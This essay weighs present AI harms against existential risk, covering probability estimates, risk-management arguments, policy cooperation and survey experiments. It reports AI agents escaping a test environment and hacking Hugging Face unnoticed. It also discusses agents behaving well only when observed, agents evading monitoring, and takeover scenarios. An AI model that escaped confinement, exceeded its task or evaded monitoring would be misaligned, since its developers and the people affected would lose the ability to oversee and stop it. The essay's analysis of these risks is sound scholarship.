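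In 2026, evidence began to come from real incidents as well as simulations. That July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) put their number at 700. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Business Today reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar incident. These cases show that agents can go well beyond their task without being told to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. They do not show that the agents wanted power, or that people had permanently lost the ability to stop them. Christiano says the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition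 to take over completely. Whether more capable agents would acquire either trait is still conjecture. If OpenAI was simply negligent, as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue, ordinary security might have prevented the incident. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, cited by Business Today, found that current systems do not yet have the capabilities that a loss of control would require.

### Whether a failure would be permanent

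Most safety engineering depends on learning from accidents, but Ord is concerned with mistakes "from which we could never recover", most obviously extinction. A lasting loss of control would also qualify, even if everyone survived. Christiano expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, politics, persuasion, the use of drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks an uncontrolled swarm could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027. Other researchers think people could lose control gradually, through many smaller harms.

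One common objection is that such scenarios confuse intelligence with power. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* argues that Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips would need planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a fair point about an AI that obeys the law, but an agent that breaks into computers is already breaking the law.

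The physical world is a more serious obstacle. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could produce a pathogen able to wipe out humanity. He says biological work depends on getting many delicate steps right, and "otherwise, drug design would be very easy". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could trick people into doing the work, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Neither reply removes the difficulty, since accomplices and robots make mistakes too. That difficulty makes sudden extinction less likely and gives people more chances to notice an attempt. It matters less for a loss of control, which an AI might bring about through software, money and persuasion.

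Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of AI catastrophe are not falsifiable. She told Scripps News that scientific claims that can't be falsified come to resemble religious arguments. Nobody can test the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, or the claim that it would not, without building it. Researchers can test some steps in the argument, such as whether training removes deception or only hides it. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason for people who predict catastrophe to say in advance which results would change their minds.

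### What the stated probabilities mean

People who accept the first three premises to some degree often sum up their view in a single probability, p(doom). Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an October essay for TIME. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. Forecasters tend to give much lower figures. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study with 89 "superforecasters", people with above-average forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts.

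| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Irving | about 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people |
| Christiano | perhaps 50% | AI takeover, without significant additional precautions |
| Turner, in NDTV | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity within 10 years |
| Hubinger, in Financial Express | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within 10 years |
| Superforecaster study, in The Irish Times | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by the end of the century |
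| AI forecasters, in Harford | less than 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 |

These figures measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Christiano's figure also depends on what people do. Even so, the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' is far too wide for definitions to explain, particularly as the superforecasters' estimate covers a much longer period.

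All of the figures are subjective probabilities, meaning they express how strongly someone believes something after considering the arguments. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Irving says he is "not claiming precision". According to his account, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Glavred, he concluded some years ago that the risk was between 10% and 90%, could not narrow it down, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle. His 50% therefore mainly reflects his view that the basic disputes are unresolved. The midpoint also depends on the range, so someone equally unsure between 0.1% and 10% would arrive at about 5% by the same method.

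Irving does not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity has either survived or not. That may accurately describe his uncertainty, but Khlaaf objects to it because it implies that no evidence available in time would reassure Irving very much.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's institute for AI ethics, thinks the spread of predictions shows that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from them. She adds that people's wishes influence their forecasts. There is probably a selection effect too, because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take jobs preventing one. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, explains that forecasts of extinction can't be tested in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait to see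 who was right, and nobody can do that with extinction. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook partly addresses this by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds. People can observe whether these happen, and the results may reveal something about the larger risks.

If Véliz is right, the figures are too weak to support a precise calculation, but they are still evidence that many well-informed people do not regard the danger as negligible. And someone with no idea of the probability of a catastrophe has no grounds for saying that it is close to zero. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, and their estimate of 0.38% is not close to zero for an event of this kind.

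### Price's reply to *Nature*

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the editors ignored a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He does not try to show that extinction is likely.

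Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. With AI the possible loss is eight billion people, so Price uses a stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. Every estimate in the table is thousands of times higher than that bound.

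Price accepts that the shuttle engineers had more objective probabilities than AI researchers do, but calls this a difference of degree. Nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches in the cold either, and risk managers often have to use rough expert judgement. In reply to an objection much like the Pascal's wager objection, he adds that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. His argument therefore depends heavily on the experts, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised existential-risk research as too narrow a field.

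The rule also makes the burden of proof uneven. Criminal courts put most of it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price similarly puts it on those who would set existential risk aside, because wrongly ignoring the risk would be much worse than wrongly studying it. He thinks *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss the concern with the certainty this burden requires.

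I think the aviation figure should not carry too much weight.

Passengers accept the risk of a flight because they want to get somewhere, and the acceptable level of risk from AI also depends on its benefits and the alternatives. But Price needs his figure only to show when a risk deserves serious assessment, and that conclusion would hold even if the figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand. His rule does not imply that existential risk should come first. *Nature*'s editors could accept the rule, support research on extinction, and still want newspapers and legislators to spend most of their time on present harms.

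### Counting only people now alive

Putting existential risk first requires a comparison, and a small calculation shows how it can come out that way without any appeal to future generations. About 8.3 billion people are alive. Suppose the chance that AI kills all of them within a decade is 1%, a tenth of the lowest figure Hubinger would accept. Suppose also that some programme of research and regulation would reduce that chance from 1% to 0.9%. The number of lives it saves, on average, is the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of people at risk:

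0.001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300,000

Another programme that was certain to save 100,000 people from present harms would save far fewer. The two would save the same number only if the first reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.0012 percentage points.

The probability must be at least modest for existential risk to come first. At Price's figure of one in ten million, removing the risk entirely would save 830 lives on average, and many present harms would take priority. A risk can therefore deserve serious study without deserving priority.

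The estimated reduction in extinction risk is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody can measure whether a research programme has lowered that risk by a tenth of a percentage point, by a thousandth of that, or not at all, whereas a hospital can check whether a corrected diagnostic tool has saved patients. A critic can accept that the danger is real and still prefer to spend money on work whose results can be checked. Counting deaths also leaves out much of what AI ethics studies, such as discrimination and surveillance, which wrong people without killing them. And while humanity as a whole can recover from present harms, some of the people harmed cannot, such as a patient who dies after a biased diagnosis.

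### When high risk makes safety worth less

Longtermists also count everyone who might live later. Bostrom's 2013 article used 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative figure. On that basis, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, challenged this reasoning in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

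*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to 5*v*. If the risk is only 1% per century, the future is worth 99*v*, and removing this century's risk raises it to 100*v*. The gain is only *v* in both cases because the risk returns after this century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a full *v* when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of that when the risk is 20%. So people who think humanity faces great danger in every century have less reason than optimists to place an astronomical value on reducing it now.

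Longtermists can escape this result by claiming that the danger is temporary. Ord expects humanity to be tested over the next few centuries and thinks it could then become a society that never poses such risks to itself again. If the risk then falls to almost nothing, surviving this century is very valuable because a very long future could follow. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for such a fall unconvincing. Some people hope that a well-controlled superintelligence would keep later risks low, but this adds another uncertain prediction about AI to an argument that already has several. Thorstad's model does not change how much people alive now would gain from reducing this century's risk, since their lives fall within this century.

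Bostrom (2026) has since raised a difficulty for that calculation as well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only existing people and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing. If people have 40 years left on average, and survivors of a successful transition would have 1,400, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of survival is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. His fuller models allow for safety progress and for people valuing extra years less and less. Under many parameter settings, they favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

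This does not make safety research less valuable, since patients want the surgery to go well, but it does mean that the interests of people alive today do not by themselves justify a long delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not claim that the existing-people view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He wanted to work out what one component of a more plausible view implies.

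The result also depends on averaging over people who never agreed to the operation. Many of them would refuse a large risk of dying soon for a chance at centuries of life, and the companies building the technology have not asked them. Véliz compares the technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled more with other people's lives than with their own.

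## The case for treating the two together

Someone can accept that AI systems already harm people and that future systems might kill everyone without thinking that the same researchers, laws or budgets should deal with both. Supporters of joint treatment have offered four reasons for it: the two kinds of harm share some causes, some policies would reduce both, ordinary harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, and one method of assessment could cover all of them. These reasons support different kinds of cooperation. Only the argument about method comes close to supporting a single ranking of priorities, and it is also the one critics in AI ethics are least likely to accept.

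### Shared causes

Because neural networks are opaque, a hospital often cannot find out why its diagnostic software recommended different treatments for two similar patients, and a laboratory cannot be sure whether an agent behaves well in general or only when it is observed. Competition makes both problems worse, since a company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut short its tests for bias and dangerous behaviour. When a handful of companies own the most capable systems, the people affected have little influence over those systems, whether the harm is a lost job or a loss of human control over AI.

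Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas make this argument most directly in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). They say researchers in both fields want to address the root causes of algorithmic harm, including competitive pressure, limited accountability and the control problem (the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want). Researchers in both fields also seem to worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later.

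In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that today's research directions and policies could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone who cares about those outcomes should pay attention to current choices. In return, researchers on immediate problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning developed by those who study long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to questions that both fields tend to miss, such as how today's data-hungry applications may change privacy norms over the long run. They classed most of their own research as work on such questions.

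The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes how algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality than exists today. It recommends studying the effects of AI over the next 5 to 15 years because people cannot easily predict what a new technology will do, and by the time they can see its effects, it is often too late to change them (the "Collingridge dilemma").

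Shared causes are a good reason for shared research into those causes and for policies that reduce them. But reducing one cause can make another worse. If one company bought all its rivals, the race would end but power would be more concentrated. If a government broke up the largest laboratories, it would spread power but might intensify the race. Someone who mainly fears extinction could therefore prefer the monopoly, while someone who mainly fears unaccountable companies would prefer the break-up.

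### One policy, different reasons

In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose "incompletely theorized agreements" on AI policy, which do not require the two fields to agree about causes. Such agreements are useful when people urgently need to act on a practical problem but cannot settle their underlying disagreement soon. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

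Stix and Maas assume that a united community has more influence over policy than a divided one, and they give three historical cases. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley ended up caricaturing their field, which arguably lost a chance to engage politicians. In 1975 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Experts who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three selected cases are weak evidence, especially since the missile experts already agreed on what they wanted to stop.

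Stix and Maas suggest four areas for agreement: norms for publishing AI research, military uses of AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. Mandatory incident reporting would be another good candidate. A law could require companies and public bodies to tell a regulator within two weeks about any serious failure of an AI system. A hospital would then have to report software that repeatedly missed a disease in black patients, and a laboratory would have to report an agent that left its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

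AI ethics and AI safety researchers can both support this law without agreeing about the risk of extinction. Ethics researchers can support it because injured patients need evidence to claim compensation, and companies rarely volunteer it. Safety researchers can support it because the reports would show whether dangerous behaviour was becoming more common.

The agreement is harder to maintain once someone drafts the details. Safety researchers will want the law to cover near misses, in which nobody was harmed. Ethics researchers will point out that discrimination seldom looks like an incident. Each rejected job applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them. A law about sudden failures would therefore work well for escaped agents but badly for biased hiring. The two sides may also disagree about publishing reports, because patients need to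 read them, but a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could help the next attacker.

Drafters could solve much of this by requiring regular statistics on how a system treats different groups, and by delaying the release of technical details. But they would have to negotiate these points openly. Stix and Maas warn against agreements that stop at vague principles such as "responsible AI development", which produce no policy and discourage people from debating their real disagreements. They also concede that an agreement of this kind may suddenly break down, because nobody has worked out where it ends, and that a quick deal on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one.

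Incident reporting is fairly safe in these respects, since a legislature can amend a reporting duty and the reports give both sides more evidence. The argument from shared remedies supports only shared policy, which is much of its appeal, because people can act on it while still thinking that their partners have the wrong priorities.

### How ordinary harms could accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the bolder claim that the harms studied in AI ethics could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with the usual picture of a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse beyond recovery. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems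 minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

Her main example takes place in 2040. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and forgeries are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread to democracies, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, while AI trading systems make markets more volatile. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself. The collapse then goes as follows:

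1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash, and riots break out.
3. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communications, whose errors had been minor, begin to fail seriously.
5. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

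Kasirzadeh examines this sequence using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. When a power station fails, for instance, other stations have to carry its load and may fail in turn. In the decisive scenario, a single superintelligence spreads its influence everywhere and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative scenario, many AI systems each disturb part of society, the disturbances reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

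Her argument depends on that loss. But societies also learn from shocks, as engineers repair flaws, legislators pass laws and people become warier of forged videos. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, want governments to build this kind of resilience. If governments succeed, ordinary harms need not accumulate. Kasirzadeh explains how resilience could decline but does not measure whether it is declining. She calls for computer simulations and for monitoring that tracks the combined effects of incidents as well as each one separately. A reporting law would supply some of the data for that monitoring. She also acknowledges that researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine.

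One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and she cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent. The step from global breakdown to irreversible loss is the weakest in the scenario. Even so, the risk of a breakdown that killed hundreds of millions of people would justify many of the same precautions, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis in which the outcome is catastrophic but not existential.

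If she is right, researchers on existential risk have their own reasons to work on disinformation and surveillance, and the two fields should jointly study how harms interact. Her argument also supports shared policy. She proposes central oversight of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of sector regulators who share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

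The accumulative hypothesis does not justify treating every present harm as an existential risk, and Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring tool can ruin careers without making society more fragile. A ranking that counts only contributions to collapse would give that injustice no weight, so an AI ethics researcher has good reason to reject such a ranking even if the hypothesis is true.

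### Assessing a risk apart from its politics

Companies routinely deal with very different risks at the same time. A chemical manufacturer may face toxic spills this year and, later, the end of demand for carbon-intensive products. Its managers can plan for both without deciding which is real. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want people who argue about AI to do the same. These people would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, place it on a grid called a risk matrix, and then decide whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (through insurance, for example) or end the activity that causes it. In a tentative version of the grid, extinction through runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact.

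They mainly recommend separating the size of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Whether AI companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, for instance, is a different question from how likely extinction is. Once people separate these questions, the complaint that existential risk is a distraction becomes a claim about scarce attention, which evidence can support or undermine. The two sides might even agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction and tolerate it for now.

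A completed matrix would come close to giving a single ranking, but it would be very hard to complete. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from below 1% to about 50%, so where extinction went on the grid would depend largely on who filled it in. Impact is even harder to rate. A company can measure a loss by its effect on the company, but a society has to decide whose losses count and how to compare a wrongful denial of benefits with a death. These decisions are political, so the separation cannot be complete.

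Sætra and Danaher recognise part of this difficulty, noting that some scholars regard supposedly objective risk assessment as a political act because the choice of risks to assess favours certain perspectives. They quote Emily Bender's view that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and they doubt that critics who agree with her would fill in a matrix with the other side. The separation is still useful for shared research, because participants can see which of their disagreements better evidence could reduce.

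### Redrawing the camps

Baum would replace the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between "intellectualists", who think people should develop AI for its intellectual merit, and "societalists", who think they should develop it for its effects on society. Societalists could disagree about which effects matter most and still work together to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, improve the technology and strengthen public policy. Baum cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which both presentists and futurists praised, as an example of technical research that serves everyone.

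Baum recommends starting with present harms, because more AI researchers and politicians care about them. He expects researchers who learn to care about the effects of current systems to keep doing so as systems become more powerful, and some of them to become interested in future generations. A presentist might not welcome this plan, because it partly treats concern about discrimination as a way to recruit people for another cause. Baum acknowledges that long-term priorities can be harsh. If all lives count equally and most lives lie in the future, a person may conclude that racial bias in criminal sentencing matters little by comparison, even though the same principle of equality is the reason to oppose that bias.

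Baum's categories are dated in one respect, because they leave no obvious place for companies that develop AI for profit, which Bender, Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors consider the main force behind the race. Kasirzadeh notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they work "for the benefit of humanity". By that account they would be societalists, like their fiercest critics.

Bristow and colleagues think dividing the field into two camps is a "false binary". They point to open-source developers, security professionals, investors, regulators and people outside the rich countries, none of whom fit neatly into AI ethics or AI safety. They worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions fall into line with their group. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and conflict more likely to escalate. One remedy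 is the "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. Doing so can be uncomfortable. Bristow and colleagues considered the topic so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had commented on their draft. They accept that real differences remain, above all over how likely AI is to escape human control.

### Co-optation

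Some AI ethics researchers expect a partnership to benefit companies and the stronger partner. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk helps a company attract investment and recruit staff. When well-known critics of the industry sign a joint statement about extinction, they lend credibility to a message that already helps the companies they criticise.

Ethics researchers, as the weaker partner, may also lose their own agenda. A joint bill might have one part on extreme risks from frontier models and another on discrimination by employers and welfare offices. If lobbyists attacked both parts, the sponsors might drop the one on discrimination to save the rest, and the ethics researchers would have used their influence to pass somebody else's law. They have some reason to expect this from experience. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers who struggled for years to get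 attention or funding for work on algorithmic harms, and some whom companies punished for raising the subject.

Ethics and safety researchers can cooperate without cooperating with companies, and many policies that both fields support, such as liability for harm, would cost companies money. The two sides can also agree in advance that each will oppose a joint bill if its sponsors drop either side's provisions. Some ethics researchers also want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk helps companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could acknowledge this without changing their view of the danger.

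These protections work only if the weaker partner can realistically leave. Withdrawing from a joint campaign for one law is much easier than withdrawing from a joint institute whose budget the other side controls, so the objection is stronger against merging organisations than against sharing policies.

### Dilution

Researchers on existential risk worry, conversely, that a field responsible for every harm from AI will spend its time on the common ones. Bristow and colleagues report the fear that working only on present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. A regulator with a hundred staff and ten thousand complaints about credit scoring will have few people free to study sabotage by AI agents. Progress on ordinary harms may not reduce existential risk either. An engineer could remove every measurable bias from a hiring system without learning anything about whether an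 agent would let people switch it off.

The objection is right that fixing bias does not solve control, but some skills and methods do carry over. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability. Work on social risks produced models whose decisions people could inspect, and researchers concerned with existential risk now try to work out what happens inside much larger networks. Expertise in government can also carry over, since a government that cannot audit a hiring system is unlikely to be able to audit a frontier model. Baum notes that disputes over ordinary AI have already led legal scholars to learn how the technology works, and he expects these disputes to create demand for AI experts in public service.

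An institution can limit dilution by giving different concerns to different teams, as Bristow and colleagues suggest. If each team has its own protected budget, a large number of ordinary complaints will not use up the time set aside for extreme cases, though somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be.

### Conflicts of value and scarce money

People in both fields can object that cooperation only postpones that decision. Bristow and colleagues describe the values of AI safety as mainly utilitarian, because it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. AI ethics gives more weight to equality or to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. Suppose a foundation can spend its last £1 million this year on either an audit of a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off benefits to several thousand poor families, or a study of how AI agents evade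 monitoring, which might slightly reduce a danger to everyone. Even trustees who agree on all the facts may disagree about which project to fund.

Prunkl and Whittlestone see a related tension between working on problems that are certain and working on problems that are extreme. They think researchers can often find subjects with fairly high stakes that are understood well enough to allow progress. That is good advice for choosing a research topic, but it does not help the trustees choose between these two applications.

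The trustees also cannot avoid ranking the two causes by splitting the money equally, since an equal split is itself a judgement about how much each deserves. They can first fund work that serves both causes, such as a public database of incidents, and rank only what remains. Treating the two together can therefore reduce the number of hard choices, but it does not show how to make the remaining ones.

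### Openly released weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. Publishing a powerful model's weights therefore spreads both power and any dangerous abilities the model has. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, widely available AI helps laboratories with little expertise make deadlier pathogens, and the concentration of AI in a few conglomerates drives inequality to historic levels.

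Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that excels at medicine, tutoring and translation but could also guide a novice through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. If the laboratory publishes the weights, a university in Nairobi can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to Swahili and test it for bias without anyone's permission. The laboratory cannot later raise the price or cut off access. But other people can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the laboratory cannot recall their copies. If the laboratory keeps the weights private, it can watch for misuse and block offenders, but it also decides who may use the model and who may inspect it.

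Each compromise leaves one side with a serious complaint. The laboratory could give the weights only to vetted researchers, which would help independent auditors. But somebody has to vet them, and giving that job to a government will not reassure people who study state surveillance. A delay before publication gives defenders time to repair flaws in software, but a vaccine against a new virus may take much longer. A legislature could instead let companies publish any model that tests show is below a certain level of danger. This is probably the best compromise because it would leave most models open, but it would also keep the most capable models, which give their owners the most power, in the hands of a few companies.

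An incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, does little to settle whether a laboratory should publish a particular model. Stix and Maas suggest that people who fear the abuse of vulnerable groups and people who fear the open development of advanced AI could both support more caution about publishing research. But people who agree on caution can still disagree about whether to publish that model.

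The disagreement also exists within each field. Some AI ethics researchers oppose the open release of image generators because people use them to make sexual images of others without consent. Many AI safety researchers need open weights to study how models work. Part of the dispute is factual, and experiments can help to settle how much a released model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine and older models. The rest is about whom people would rather trust with a dangerous tool.

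A laboratory that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. This is a strong reason to withhold the weights of a model that clearly makes it easier to produce a virus. It does not justify letting the laboratory decide alone, because years of exclusive control could give a company a position that is also very hard to reverse.

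## Whether the two concerns compete: evidence from research, opinion and policy

Many critics of AI safety hold the distraction hypothesis, the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. This hypothesis combines several claims: that the public worries less about present harms, that researchers neglect them, that funders pay for less work on them, and that legislators do less about them. Some of these could be true and others false, but people usually accept or reject them all together.

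Each claim is about what would have happened otherwise. Newspapers might print more stories about biased algorithms than they did two years ago, but stories about existential risk could still have displaced some if editors would otherwise have printed even more. A story about extinction might also displace one about football rather than one about biased algorithms. To test for displacement, researchers need to compare people or institutions that heard a lot about existential risk with similar ones that did not. They have done this in experiments on public concern, but the evidence on research, funding and legislation is weaker.

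### Public concern

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

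Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were all about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's about its immediate dangers, and the third's about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the content and not the writing.

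The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. If existential risk distracts people from immediate risks, those who read about catastrophe should have rated the immediate risks lower than the control group did.

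The catastrophe headlines did work as intended. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
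| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce a few small values by chance. The only change in the table that clearly passes the threshold is an increase, so reading about catastrophe may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

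The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly misses the threshold. The third study did not reproduce it. That study's estimate and unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the people it sampled. But half of the second study's participants were British, while the third study's were American. Participants in the second study also rated only one statement of each kind, whereas those in the third rated all of them. The third study would be worth repeating in Britain.

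In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally on impact.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about scarce attention, because respondents can give every risk the top rating, while newspapers have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings and support for a petition in the earlier studies, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Many critics also fear that stories about extinction will replace stories about bias. People who never read the stories about bias may well worry less about bias as a result, and comparing people who read about extinction with a group that read nothing cannot detect that effect.

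Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The participants were members of the public on a survey website, but critics worry at least as much about legislators, journalists and grantmakers.

### Worry and willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

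Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which did consistently well however they were worded. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, this was true across all demographics, but in the detailed results existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Unlike the Zurich ratings, this method forces people to choose, but it does not test whether one concern crowds out another. One message can only win if another loses, so the scores would look competitive even if concern about every theme were rising. Still, if messages about extinction prompt as little public action as the result suggests, they are probably not distracting many volunteers from campaigns about jobs.

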